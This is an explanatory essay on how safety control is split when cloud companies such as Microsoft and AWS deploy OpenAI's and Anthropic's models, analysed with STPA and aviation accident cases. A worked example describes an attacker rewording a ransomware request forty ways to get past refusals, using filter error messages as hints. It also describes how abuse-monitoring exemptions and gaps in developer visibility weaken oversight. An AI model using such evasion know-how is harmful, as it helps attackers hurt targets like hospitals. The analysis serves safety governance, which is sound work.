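# Split safety control when a cloud company deploys another developer's AI models

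## The Microsoft and OpenAI arrangement and the idea of a control action

Some of the most capable AI models reach the public through a company that did not build them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trains the GPT series of language models. Microsoft runs copies of those models in its data centres, builds them into products such as the Bing search engine, and sells access to them through Azure, its cloud computing business. In this arrangement, OpenAI is the developer, the company that trains a model. Microsoft is the cloud partner, a company that runs another company's model on its own infrastructure, in its own products or for its customers.

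Each company can take only some of the measures that keep such a model safe. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which was supposed to approve the most capable models before either company released them. Microsoft nevertheless released an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained, to Bing users in India in a test before the board had approved it.

The way the board worked is part of the explanation. A more basic reason is that Microsoft could run the model on its own machines and put it in its own search engine without any action by OpenAI.

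### What Microsoft supplies and what it receives

The partnership began in 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, the competition regulator, studied this and two similar deals. Their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), puts Microsoft's investment at $13.75 billion by October 2024. Microsoft also supplies computing power that few companies could match. In 2020 it announced a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use and said the machine was among the top five publicly disclosed supercomputers in the world.

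Much of the money returns to Microsoft because OpenAI committed to spending billions of dollars on Azure, so Microsoft in effect made part of its investment in computing time. The FTC staff call this circular spending. Microsoft also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue, part ownership of the company and the use of its models. When the companies signed a new agreement in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) valued Microsoft's stake of roughly 27 percent at about $135 billion and promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. A year later, Microsoft said it took in about $10 billion from the OpenAI agreements in a single quarter, close to 11 percent of its revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026).

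Microsoft and OpenAI are less closely tied than they were when GPT-4 went into Bing. Under terms that OpenAI (2026) announced in April 2026, Microsoft keeps its licence to the models through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's products still normally ship first on Azure, though OpenAI may now sell them through any cloud provider. The next day, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) announced a limited preview of OpenAI's latest models for Amazon's cloud customers. Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026) reported that by July Microsoft was moving to a mix of its own models and other companies'. The practice of running one company's model on another company's machines has therefore spread.

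### Why it matters who holds the weights

Microsoft receives a copy of the model, which matters more for safety than anything else it receives. A language model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that training gradually adjusts until the model predicts text well. Training is the slow and expensive part. Once it is over, anyone who has the weights, the software that does arithmetic with them and enough suitable chips can run the model, even without the developer's permission.

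Whoever holds a copy of the model can train it further, and so weaken the refusals that the developer trained into it. They can also put it behind a different interface, or keep using an old version after the developer has withdrawn it everywhere else. The developer cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's machines, so it has to ask the holder to do so or rely on a contract.

In a statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit in October 2023, OpenAI (2023) wrote that it did not distribute the weights of its most powerful models outside OpenAI and "our technology partner Microsoft". Other companies used the models through an API, a programming interface that let them send text to OpenAI's servers and receive text back without receiving the weights. In a November 2023 interview that the FTC staff quote, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared,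 "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". The details of those rights have changed since then, but under the 2025 agreement they still cover the weights and the software that runs them.

Microsoft is probably no longer the only outside company that holds OpenAI's model weights. OpenAI has since made its frontier models, the most capable ones, generally available on Amazon's cloud. Amazon advertises a service for building agents on them in which all inference (running the model) takes place on Amazon Bedrock, its platform for hosting AI models. If so, the weights must be on Amazon's hardware in some form. This doesn't establish what Amazon is permitted to do with them, since a company can store a model without being free to do much with it.

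### Three routes to the user

The same model can reach people in different ways, and what each company can do about a problem depends on which way it came.

ChatGPT is OpenAI's own service, run on rented servers. OpenAI chooses which model answers, sets the rules of use and closes the accounts of people who break them. It also investigates and monitors abuse after release, which its 2023 statement described as its own continuing work. Microsoft supplied the servers, and for years it supplied all of them. ChatGPT users deal with OpenAI and have no particular reason to know whose data centre an answer came from.

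Azure OpenAI is a hosted service through which Microsoft's customers build on OpenAI's models. A bank that wants an assistant for its staff, for example, can buy GPT models from Microsoft without opening an account with OpenAI. According to Microsoft's customer documentation, Microsoft runs the models in its own Azure environment, and they do not interact with any service that OpenAI operates. OpenAI cannot see what the bank's staff type or what the model answers. Automated checks look for signs of abuse, and Microsoft employees review any flagged conversations that need human review. If a customer uses a GPT model on Azure OpenAI to write malicious software, OpenAI will have no record of it and will learn of it only if Microsoft or someone else reports it to them.

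Bing Chat, which Microsoft later renamed Copilot, is a partner product, meaning one that the cloud partner builds on the developer's model and offers under its own name. It ran on a mixture of Microsoft and OpenAI technology that included GPT-4. According to Microsoft (2023), its engineers wrote standing instructions to guide the model's behaviour, added filters that could stop an answer before the user saw it, included links to source websites so that people would not rely too heavily on unsupported answers, and capped the number of exchanges in a session because long conversations tended to drift. These measures do not change the model's weights, but they mean that two products built on GPT-4 can behave quite differently, and that a safety test of ChatGPT is only partial evidence about Bing Chat. Microsoft therefore ran a further safety review of its own on the finished product.

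The test in India took the Bing route. It was Microsoft's search engine and Microsoft's users, with OpenAI's model underneath.

### Controllers, control actions and feedback

Safety engineers have terms for this sort of situation. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory that treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts use its companion hazard analysis method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), to look for such failures before anyone gets hurt.

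The theory grew out of dissatisfaction with an older approach, in which engineers take a system apart, estimate how likely each part is to break, and combine the estimates. That works well when the parts behave independently. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, collect cases where it would have found nothing. In one, a rental company in Washington state had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars on the state's ferries, and nobody could drive them ashore until enough tow trucks arrived. The device and the ferries had both worked as intended. The problem came from the interaction between the rental company and the ferry system, though each was acting sensibly on its own.

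A tenant taking a shower in a rented flat illustrates the terms. The tenant is a *controller*, a person or thing (such as a thermostat or a piece of software) that acts to keep something within safe bounds. The flow of hot water is the *controlled process*. Turning the tap is a *control action*, a decision or command that a controller uses to keep a system safe. The feel of the water on the tenant's hand is *feedback*, the information a controller receives about the process. The tenant's belief that the tap gives pleasantly warm water at its usual mark is a *process model*, the STAMP literature's term for a controller's picture of the process.

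The landlord then turns up the boiler to kill bacteria, but tells nobody. The tenant sets the tap to the usual mark, steps into the shower and gets scalded. The tap and boiler both work, but the tenant was wrong about how hot the water would be because the landlord had changed it, and the landlord was not the one exposed to the danger.

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, stress that a process model always reflects reality imperfectly. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, calls it the controller's beliefs and gives the example of a spacecraft computer that shuts off a thruster in flight. According to Leveson and Thomas, the Mars Polar Lander was lost this way. Its legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded, and the software mistook the signals for a touchdown and cut the descent engines 40 metres above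 the surface.

For a deployed AI model, the controlled process is the model together with the people using it. Control actions include approving a release, filtering an output and suspending a customer. Feedback comes from test results, complaints and records of conversations. A safety team's process model includes which version is live, in which countries, and who approved it.

Analysts who use STPA ask how each control action could cause harm. A controller might give a command when it is unsafe, or fail to give it when it is needed. The command might also come too early or too late, stop too soon, or go on too long. The release in India was a control action that came too early, if judged by a rule that the joint board approves first. This does not settle who was at fault or whether any user was harmed.

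Existing theory is of limited help here. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STAMP to classify the ways people might lose control of AI systems, but it considers only a simple form of control loop. It lists systems "where no single controller exists" among the cases it does not fully address, and a model overseen jointly by two companies comes close to that. Leveson and Thomas describe how aviation handles a similar problem. If every airline flew when and where it liked, too many aircraft would try to land at Heathrow at five in the afternoon, so air traffic control has authority over the airlines and keeps their aircraft apart. The nearest equivalent between OpenAI and Microsoft was the DSB, which had only the authority the two companies chose to give it.

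### What counts as split control

*Split control* is an arrangement in which two organisations each hold some of the control actions over one deployed model.

The definition applies to a "deployed" model, meaning one in use in a particular place. GPT-4 in ChatGPT and GPT-4 in Bing Chat came from the same training, but different people could intervene in each. An organisation "holds" a control action if it can carry out that action without the other organisation's help. A right to be consulted or a 27 percent shareholding does not count, although both may well influence the people who give the commands.

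Feedback, which is not part of the definition, is also divided in practice, though not necessarily in the same way as control actions. When someone abuses a GPT model through Azure OpenAI, Microsoft is the company that can see it, but OpenAI is the company that trains the models to refuse. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 after outside experts had tested how far the model could help with hacking. One firm can therefore know about a fault while the other has the best means of fixing it.

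When a developer releases open weights, as Meta did with its Llama 2 models in 2023, anyone can download them and the developer keeps almost no control afterwards. Meta can go to court over the terms of its licence, but it cannot recall the copies or see what they produce. Whoever hosts the model decides on its safeguards. Microsoft switched on its own content filter by default for the copies of Llama 2 on its platform, but someone running the same model on their own computer does not have to use a filter. The 2025 agreement also allows OpenAI to publish the weights of models that meet certain capability criteria.

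Ordinary server rental, such as ChatGPT running on Azure, is at the other extreme. The developer keeps nearly all the control actions. It can change the model overnight, tighten a filter or withdraw the service, but the owner of the servers can always shut off the machines. That would stop a dangerous model, but it would also stop everything else the developer runs on them, so it is a poor remedy for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

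Azure OpenAI and Bing Chat fall between these extremes. Microsoft can block an answer, suspend a customer or launch a feature by itself, while OpenAI determines what the model learns before Microsoft receives it. The boundaries are blurred, since a server company that polices its tenants closely enough starts to resemble a cloud partner. The pattern is also no longer unique to Microsoft. OpenAI now promotes a similar division of control to Amazon's customers, telling them they can build on its models using "AWS-native security and governance controls".

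## Which control actions each company holds

OpenAI makes most of the safety decisions about a GPT model before Microsoft receives a copy, and Microsoft makes most of them afterwards. The table lists these decisions in the order they come up during a model's life. The column for OpenAI's own service covers ChatGPT and the API that OpenAI sells directly to businesses.

| Control action | OpenAI's own service | Azure OpenAI | Bing Chat | Feedback |
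|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI sees the results; Microsoft has rights to the methods |
| Safety training | OpenAI | OpenAI, but customers can train a copy further | OpenAI | OpenAI's tests; Microsoft's tests of customers' altered copies |
| Release approval | OpenAI, with the joint board for the most capable models | Microsoft, with the joint board | Microsoft, with the joint board | Test reports from both companies |
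| System prompt | OpenAI in ChatGPT, the customer on the API | The customer | Microsoft | The writer's own tests and users' complaints |
| Content filters | OpenAI | Microsoft, with some settings left to the customer | Microsoft | The operator sees what its filter blocks |
| Admission of customers | OpenAI | Microsoft | Microsoft | Applications and account details |
| Usage rules | OpenAI | Microsoft | Microsoft | Reports of violations |
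| Abuse monitoring | OpenAI | Microsoft | Microsoft | Flagged conversations, except where a customer has an exemption |
| Suspension of a user | OpenAI | Microsoft suspends the customer; the customer removes its own users | Microsoft | Results of the monitoring |
| Rollback or shutdown | OpenAI; Microsoft can cut off its servers | Microsoft | Microsoft | Monitoring and incident reports |
| Security of the weights | OpenAI, and Microsoft as owner of the servers | Microsoft | Microsoft | Each company watches its own systems |

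### Before users arrive

OpenAI trains the model and teaches it what to refuse, whoever later deploys it. Microsoft says its staff worked with OpenAI on red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) before Bing Chat's launch. The October 2025 agreement also gives Microsoft rights to the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models. Those rights last until 2030 or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most of the work people do), whichever comes first. Microsoft can therefore learn a good deal about why a model behaves as it does, but it can't change that behaviour in ChatGPT.

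Azure customers can undo some of an OpenAI model's safety training by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples. Microsoft tests the fine-tuned model for harmful answers and logs only whether the customer may deploy it. OpenAI does not see the customer's examples, according to Microsoft's data document, last revised on 3 October 2025. So Microsoft is responsible for checking whether OpenAI's safety training still works after fine-tuning.

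Besides approving the release, someone has to write the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Microsoft wrote it for Bing Chat. It also built partly automated tests for harmful and unsupported answers and updated them each time the product changed. On Azure OpenAI, the customer writes the system prompt, so a bank with a new staff assistant has to arrange its own tests.

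### Filters on Azure and who can relax them

Azure's content filters are classifiers, AI models that sort text into categories. Microsoft runs them on both the customer's input and the GPT model's output. According to Microsoft's June 2026 description of the default settings, the main classifiers check for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, grade the text as safe, low, medium or high, and block anything graded medium or higher. Microsoft gives "I hate you! You are so stupid." as an example of low-grade hate, which the filter allows. The filter blocks a statement that old people should not be hired, which counts as medium. Other filters check for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model out of its refusals, and for protected text and code in the model's answers.

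Microsoft trained and tested the four main classifiers in eight languages, including English, Chinese and Portuguese but not Hindi or Arabic. It warns that quality might vary in other languages and tells customers to do their own testing.

Every customer can adjust the severity thresholds. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter partly or fully off, and in June 2026 Microsoft accepted applications only from those with a Microsoft account team or a place in an eligible programme. Under the published procedure, OpenAI has no part in the decision. This matters because the filter is a backup for when OpenAI's training fails, and OpenAI may not know that a customer has switched it off.

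Microsoft also decides who may use the models. Most are open to any Azure customer, but Microsoft labels some as limited access and sets the criteria for using them. Customers agree to Microsoft's terms and code of conduct, which can differ from OpenAI's usage policies.

### Abuse monitoring and its exemptions

A filter checks one request at a time, while abuse monitoring looks for patterns across many. Microsoft says in an undated description of its system that it scores a customer's traffic by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks deliberate. Repeated jailbreak attempts raise the score. Microsoft may then sample the suspicious prompts and answers. An AI model reviews the sample first, and an employee may look at it if the automated review is unavailable or its confidence is too low.

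Microsoft stores the material for human review in the customer's chosen geography, and OpenAI has no access to it. A reviewer needs a manager's approval and a specially secured computer to see the material, and looks it up by request ID. For models that customers deploy in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there.

Customers that handle material they do not want Microsoft's staff to read, such as medical records, can apply for an exemption from human review. If Microsoft approves, it stops storing their prompts for that purpose. Automated review may continue, and if it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can limit the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers. None of these documents gives the number of exempt customers, so it is hard to judge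 how much traffic the exemption affects.

OpenAI makes similar exceptions on its own service. By default, it keeps abuse logs from its API, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Under the terms in place in November 2026, approved customers can have their content left out of these logs. OpenAI can withdraw a customer's exemption for particular models, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then keep and read content that its classifiers flag. On Azure, Microsoft decides whether to grant or limit the exemption.

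OpenAI is also trying to detect patterns without reading the content. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated checks compare related requests. The requests are kept on storage that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer sees the full alert and may share more if it wants to appeal. If this works as described, OpenAI will be able to act on misuse without knowing exactly what its customers typed, so a developer does not always have a full view even when it serves customers directly.

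### One harmful request on two routes

Suppose an employee of a small software company wants a program that locks a hospital's files until the hospital pays a ransom. The company pays for access to a GPT model. The model refuses the direct request, so the employee sends forty reworded versions that present the program as a security exercise.

If the company uses OpenAI's API, OpenAI receives every version of the request. It can block a request, rely on the model's training to refuse it, or suspend the company's access. Unless the company has an exemption, OpenAI can also keep the forty attempts in its logs and review them together. If one disguise works, OpenAI's safety staff may be able to find out which one, though OpenAI can't train on the company's text without permission.

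If the same company uses Azure OpenAI, Microsoft receives the forty versions instead. Microsoft's default text filters have no category for malicious code. The jailbreak filter may still catch some of the disguises, and if it does, it returns an error that names the category. The error helps an honest programmer find the problem, but it also shows the employee what to reword.

A version of the request that passes the filter reaches the model, where OpenAI's earlier safety training still protects the hospital even though OpenAI cannot see the request. If the training fails, Microsoft's output filters check the answer, again for the categories on their list.

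Microsoft's abuse monitoring may then detect the repeated jailbreak attempts. If Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails its customer, the software company, rather than the employee. The company usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem, and it can take away the employee's access. If the abuse is severe or continues, Microsoft can suspend the company's access, which also cuts off everyone else there who was using the model for ordinary work.

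OpenAI gets no log and no email. Microsoft may privately tell OpenAI what it learns, but its published procedure does not include that step. A suspension on Azure does not by itself close an account with OpenAI, so the employee could try the successful disguise there. With an exemption from human review on Azure, Microsoft's staff would not read the forty attempts either, and detection would depend on automated checks.

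### What the contract says about safety

The companies have announced their agreements in short summaries, mainly about money, exclusivity and intellectual property. The October 2025 summary, a joint announcement by OpenAI and Microsoft, explicitly mentions safety only once. It says Microsoft's rights include models that OpenAI builds after reaching AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". It does not specify who decides which guardrails are appropriate, or what happens if the companies disagree.

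The same agreement allows Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology for this before OpenAI declares AGI, the resulting models are subject to thresholds on computing power, set well above the amount used to train leading models at the time. The announcement includes no reason for the thresholds, which may serve a safety purpose but could equally protect OpenAI from a competitor.

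The April 2026 amendment ended the exclusivity of Microsoft's licence. It also lets OpenAI launch a product on another cloud first if Microsoft cannot support what the product needs and chooses not to. OpenAI and Microsoft did not mention safety, the guardrails or the expert panel in their announcement. Since the amendment modifies the earlier agreement, the guardrail clause may well still stand.

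Neither announcement states whether Microsoft would have to remove a model from Azure if OpenAI discovered a dangerous fault in it, or how quickly. They also do not state whether Microsoft must report abuse to OpenAI, or whether the joint board's approval is a condition of the licence. The full contract may cover all of these points.

On 12 June 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, reported that the AI developer Anthropic had asked it to revoke all users' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models that had been available for three days. Anthropic made the decision but had to ask AWS to carry it out. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic gave a US government export control directive as the reason. AWS had little reason to argue with a request backed by a government order, so the case is weak evidence about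 what would happen if a developer asked for a withdrawal on its own judgement and the cloud partner stood to lose money.

### Who can reach the weights

More than one company holds the weights, so a thief could steal them by getting past just one company's security. Microsoft's rights cover the weights, the code that runs them, and the code for fine-tuning. An engineer with access to all three would have the essentials for running an altered version of the model.

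The announcements do not specify which people at Microsoft have that access. Microsoft's data document explains in some detail how an employee gets permission to read a customer's flagged prompts, but it does not similarly explain access to the weights. A product team might be able to call the model, as a customer does, but not copy it, or access might be much wider.

OpenAI said in July 2026 that AWS's operators have no technical means of signing in to the machines that run OpenAI's models on Bedrock. Amazon designed this restriction to protect customers' data, but it should also make it harder for an insider to copy model weights from a running machine. We can't infer from it how AWS stores the weights elsewhere.

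### How other clouds divide the work

Companies have tried several ways of dividing control, including the one OpenAI and Microsoft use. These arrangements differ most in which company can see signs of misuse.

| Arrangement | Who operates the model | Where flagged prompts stay | Can the developer see them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT on Azure OpenAI | Microsoft | With Microsoft | No |
| GPT on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | With AWS | No, in the default and no-retention settings |
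| Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock, June 2026 | AWS | With Anthropic | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock, November 2026 | AWS | With AWS | No |
| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud | Not stated | In Google's cloud | Not stated |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | On Azure or Anthropic's infrastructure | Yes |

Control over OpenAI's models is split on Bedrock much as it is on Azure, but with even less human review. AWS keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days, but only for automated checks, according to the November 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS may, however, review apparent images of child sexual abuse and report them to the authorities. For other suspected violations, AWS may email the customer for an explanation, and it can suspend a customer who breaks the rules or does not reply.

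The same approach extends to models that would be especially useful to an attacker. In August 2026 Amazon began offering eligible customers GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model that OpenAI trained specifically for cybersecurity. Amazon described it as designed so that nobody can access the prompts or outputs, and customers do not have to share any data with OpenAI. Safety therefore depends heavily on which customers AWS admits, because no human reviewer is reading the traffic to notice if it admits the wrong one.

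Anthropic took a different position when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. To use the model, Bedrock customers had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days and could have people review them. Until then, Anthropic had not seen what Bedrock customers typed. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher quoted by InfoQ, objected that this destroyed the main reason for using Bedrock, its neutral position between customers and AI developers.

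Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of a jailbreak in which the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. The software company's employee with the forty disguises did something similar. A developer that sees none of the traffic cannot look for these attacks, and a cloud partner can look for them only in the traffic on its own platform.

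By November, the arrangement on Bedrock had changed. AWS still kept all Claude Fable 5 traffic for 30 days unless the customer had a temporary exemption, but AWS staff did any human review, and AWS did not share the retained material with Anthropic. Anthropic likewise states that retained data stays with AWS on Bedrock and with Google on Google Cloud. Anthropic now sets the retention rule, while AWS keeps the data and reviews flagged material. Anthropic also applies its usage policy and classifiers that check incoming requests on every platform, according to its *Covered Models* list, updated to 9 November 2026. It is less clear how much Anthropic learns when one of those classifiers flags a Bedrock request.

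Microsoft's cloud includes both extremes of control. A business can buy GPT and Claude through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, and pay for both on its Azure bill. Microsoft runs the GPT models, but it states that Anthropic operates Claude and processes the data. This applies even when Claude runs on Azure hardware. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* says that content flagged for review by Anthropic's safety systems stays on Azure, while classifier scores and account identifiers go to the company's own systems. Azure hosts some Claude models, but the most capable, Fable and Mythos, run on Anthropic's infrastructure, so Anthropic can sell them in Foundry without putting their weights on Azure.

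A cloud partner can therefore sell a model without taking over its monitoring. The OpenAI arrangement was the two companies' choice, not a technical necessity. It also suits customers who don't want the developer to see their data, sometimes including Microsoft itself. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* reported that Microsoft limited its internal use of the model because of Anthropic's retention rule.

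Anthropic has since designed a system that gives the customer more of the feedback, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from around the start of September 2026. The activity data is stored in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems search the data for signs of serious misuse and send any alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic planned to offer this on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds from that autumn. The system should work well against a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen password, since the customer wants to catch them too. It is less suited to cases where the customer is the attacker, because the customer would receive the alerts about its own misuse.

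## How two safety reviews can be combined, and how each combination fails

Having both the developer and the cloud partner review a model before release is usually safer than having only one review. How much safer depends heavily on how the companies combine the two reviews, and the gain can disappear if one company leaves the work to the other. Engineers faced the same problem long before AI, in steelworks, rockets and air traffic control.

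### Boundary areas and overlap areas

Jacques Leplat, a French psychologist who studied industrial accidents, suggested that accidents are most likely where two controllers meet. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) takes up the idea. In a *boundary area*, two controllers run neighbouring processes and it is unclear who is responsible for the place where they meet, so each may assume the other is acting. In an *overlap area*, two controllers influence the same process, so their actions may conflict.

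One of Leplat's examples is a steelworks where a signal showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace. The signal broke and stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments were each waiting for the other to repair it. Leplat also cites a study of the steel industry in which 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage happened where groups worked together, although such areas were a small part of the whole. The study covers only one industry, and the shared jobs may have been harder to begin with, so it is difficult to say how much of the danger came from the sharing.

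A boundary problem contributed to a much worse accident over northern Iraq in 1994. American fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone, and controllers in a radar aircraft tracked the traffic. One controller handled aircraft flying to and from the zone, and another handled aircraft inside it. The formal procedure was for the first to hand each aircraft over to the second at the border. The crews had dropped this step for army helicopters because they normally spent only a few minutes just inside the zone, and two handovers hardly seemed worth the trouble.

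On 14 April, two Black Hawk helicopters flew much deeper into the zone. The first controller was still responsible for them but thought they were near the border, and the second did not know they were there. When the pilots of two F-15 fighters reported an unknown radar contact, nobody told them that it might be friendly. The pilots mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. The officer in charge of the controllers later testified that nobody was specifically responsible for watching helicopters in the zone.

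Leveson finds many other causes, including incompatible radios and the pilots' haste. The cause most relevant to two companies is that the Army's helicopters and the Air Force's fighters had separate chains of command, which met only fairly high up. Leveson cites a suggestion that trouble at a boundary grows with the number of management levels between the workers and their common manager. OpenAI and Microsoft have no common manager, so a joint body such as the DSB has to stand in for one.

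A collision over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002 shows the overlap problem clearly. A Russian airliner and a cargo Boeing 757 were converging, and both carried TCAS, a device that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and gives them instructions for avoiding a collision. According to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), TCAS instructed the Russian crew to climb and the 757's crew to descend. Almost at the same moment, a Swiss air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. They followed the controller while the 757's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. The collision killed 71 people, according to the official German inquiry, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

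The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS, or if both had followed the controller. The investigators, quoted by FlightGlobal, wrote that the design of TCAS allows only one procedure, which is to follow its advice even when it contradicts air traffic control. The international rules were less clear, and FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. The crews needed an unambiguous rule about whose instruction to follow when two conflict.

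Suppose the developer tests a chatbot's model mainly in English and expects the cloud company, which knows its own markets, to test it in Hindi. The cloud company thinks of language as a property of the model and assumes that the developer has already tested its Hindi. As a result, nobody checks the Hindi answers, and neither company knows they are unchecked.

In a hypothetical conflict, a chatbot turns hostile in long conversations, and the partner's engineers control this with an extra line in the system prompt. The developer fixes the fault in a new version and asks the partner to delete the line. That evening, other engineers at the partner get complaints about a different problem in the new version and switch back to the old one, which now runs without the line that controlled its hostility. Each change was reasonable by itself, as was each aircraft's descent before the Überlingen collision.

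### Four ways an approval can be unsafe

STPA helps analysts look for such problems before a release. They begin with the harm they want to prevent, then describe the hazard, a system state that could lead to that harm in bad enough conditions. For a deployed model, the hazard might be that people are using a version with a serious fault that nobody has dealt with. The analysts then ask when each control action could cause the hazard. Leveson and Thomas sort the answers into four kinds: a missing command, a command that is unsafe in the circumstances, a command at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and a command that stops too soon or goes on too long. The fourth kind applies only to commands that continue for some time, such as pressing a brake.

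Each entry has to name the controller and the circumstances. An entry that says only that approving a model is dangerous would, taken literally, stop a company from ever releasing one. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an automatic brake on an aircraft. Braking is essential after landing but dangerous during a normal take-off, so the entry has to mention the take-off. The analysts then rewrite the entry as a constraint, which states what the controller must or must not do. In this case, the automatic system must not brake during a normal take-off.

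An approval is a permission that lasts until somebody withdraws it, so all four kinds apply. The table shows hypothetical cases of "approve deployment" for a developer and a cloud partner.

| Kind | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The partner does not approve a corrected version while people are using one with a known serious fault | A named person at the partner must decide on a safety fix within a set time |
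| Given when unsafe | The developer approves a model for a product whose web search it has not tested | The partner must let the developer test the finished product before approval |
| Given when unsafe | The partner approves a release in a language in which neither company has tested the model | Every required test must have a named owner, and approval must wait for the result |
| Given for too wide a release | The partner approves a release to all users when the tests support only a small trial | Each approval must state the countries, the number of users and an end date |
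| Too early | The partner approves and starts the release before the developer has finished its review | The release software must require both companies' approval before it starts |
| Wrong order | The developer approves the product before the partner makes a major change to it | The partner must notify the developer of major changes and wait for a new approval |
| Goes on too long | The developer leaves its approval in place after its own users report a serious fault | The developer must tell the partner within a day, and either company may stop the release alone |
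| Stops too soon | The developer withdraws its approval while a hospital depends on the model and has no replacement | Except in an emergency, the developer must give notice and have a safe replacement ready |

In the first row, refusal leaves people at risk, even though it looks like the cautious choice. Delay can do the same under any joint procedure, because a committee that takes three weeks to review a new model may take as long to review a repair.

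The last two constraints conflict. A company with the right to stop a release could use it when stopping does harm, and the two companies may disagree about what counts as an emergency. A rule of precedence would help. For example, a stop could take effect immediately and stay in force until both companies agreed to restart, and they could debate later whether it was necessary.

Two companies could require both approvals for a release but let either company end it, since it is reasonable to make stopping easier than starting. Leveson and Thomas note that it can be an advantage to let any of several operators who sees something unsafe abort an operation without going through a chain of command. The drawback they give is "diffusion of responsibility", in which each operator may assume that another is watching. The two companies would therefore still have to say who is monitoring complaints.

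Even a single company can fail to name owners for its safety controls. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the safety controls of a generic AI developer from published frameworks, laws and other public documents. It covers AI systems that a developer uses internally, with no partner involved. Four control actions had no named owner, including incident reporting and the authority to pause or restrict a system. The documents identified somebody who could widen a deployment, but nobody who could narrow it. Developers may well have such people without naming them publicly, but a partner would still need to know whom to contact.

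A further step in STPA is to ask why somebody would take the unsafe action. For example, the partner's release manager might start a release too early because they did not receive, or misread, the message that the developer's review was still open. There might be no agreed way to send such a message. Or the manager might know that the review is open but follow a company procedure that does not mention the developer.

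One team can easily misread another's message. Before the Black Hawk shootdown, the lead fighter pilot radioed that he was "engaged". An officer aboard the radar aircraft, who was responsible for making sure that pilots followed the rules on opening fire, testified that he thought this meant they were going down for a closer look. A cloud company could similarly misread a message such as "no concerns so far" from a developer's safety team. The companies can reduce the risk by agreeing on a fixed form of approval that names the model version, the product and the countries.

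Leveson and Thomas call STPA a worst-case method. An analyst still lists an unsafe action when the partner has a good output filter, because the filter might fail. The method therefore produces a list of what to prevent, without estimating how often each item would happen or how much a second review would help.

### Four decision rules and their error rates

Two companies that each review a model can turn their verdicts into a decision in four simple ways:

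- *The developer's review decides.* The release goes ahead if the developer approves, whatever the partner finds.
- *The partner's review decides.* The release goes ahead if the partner approves, whatever the developer finds.
- *Both must approve.* Either company can block the release. The DSB was meant to work roughly like this.
- *Either approval suffices.* The release goes ahead unless both companies refuse.

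The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model has a serious defect, such as recommending dangerous drug doses when a question is worded a certain way. The developer's review catches the defect with probability 0.8, and the partner's with probability 0.7. Suppose also that the reviews are independent, so the partner is just as likely to catch a defect the developer missed as one the developer found.

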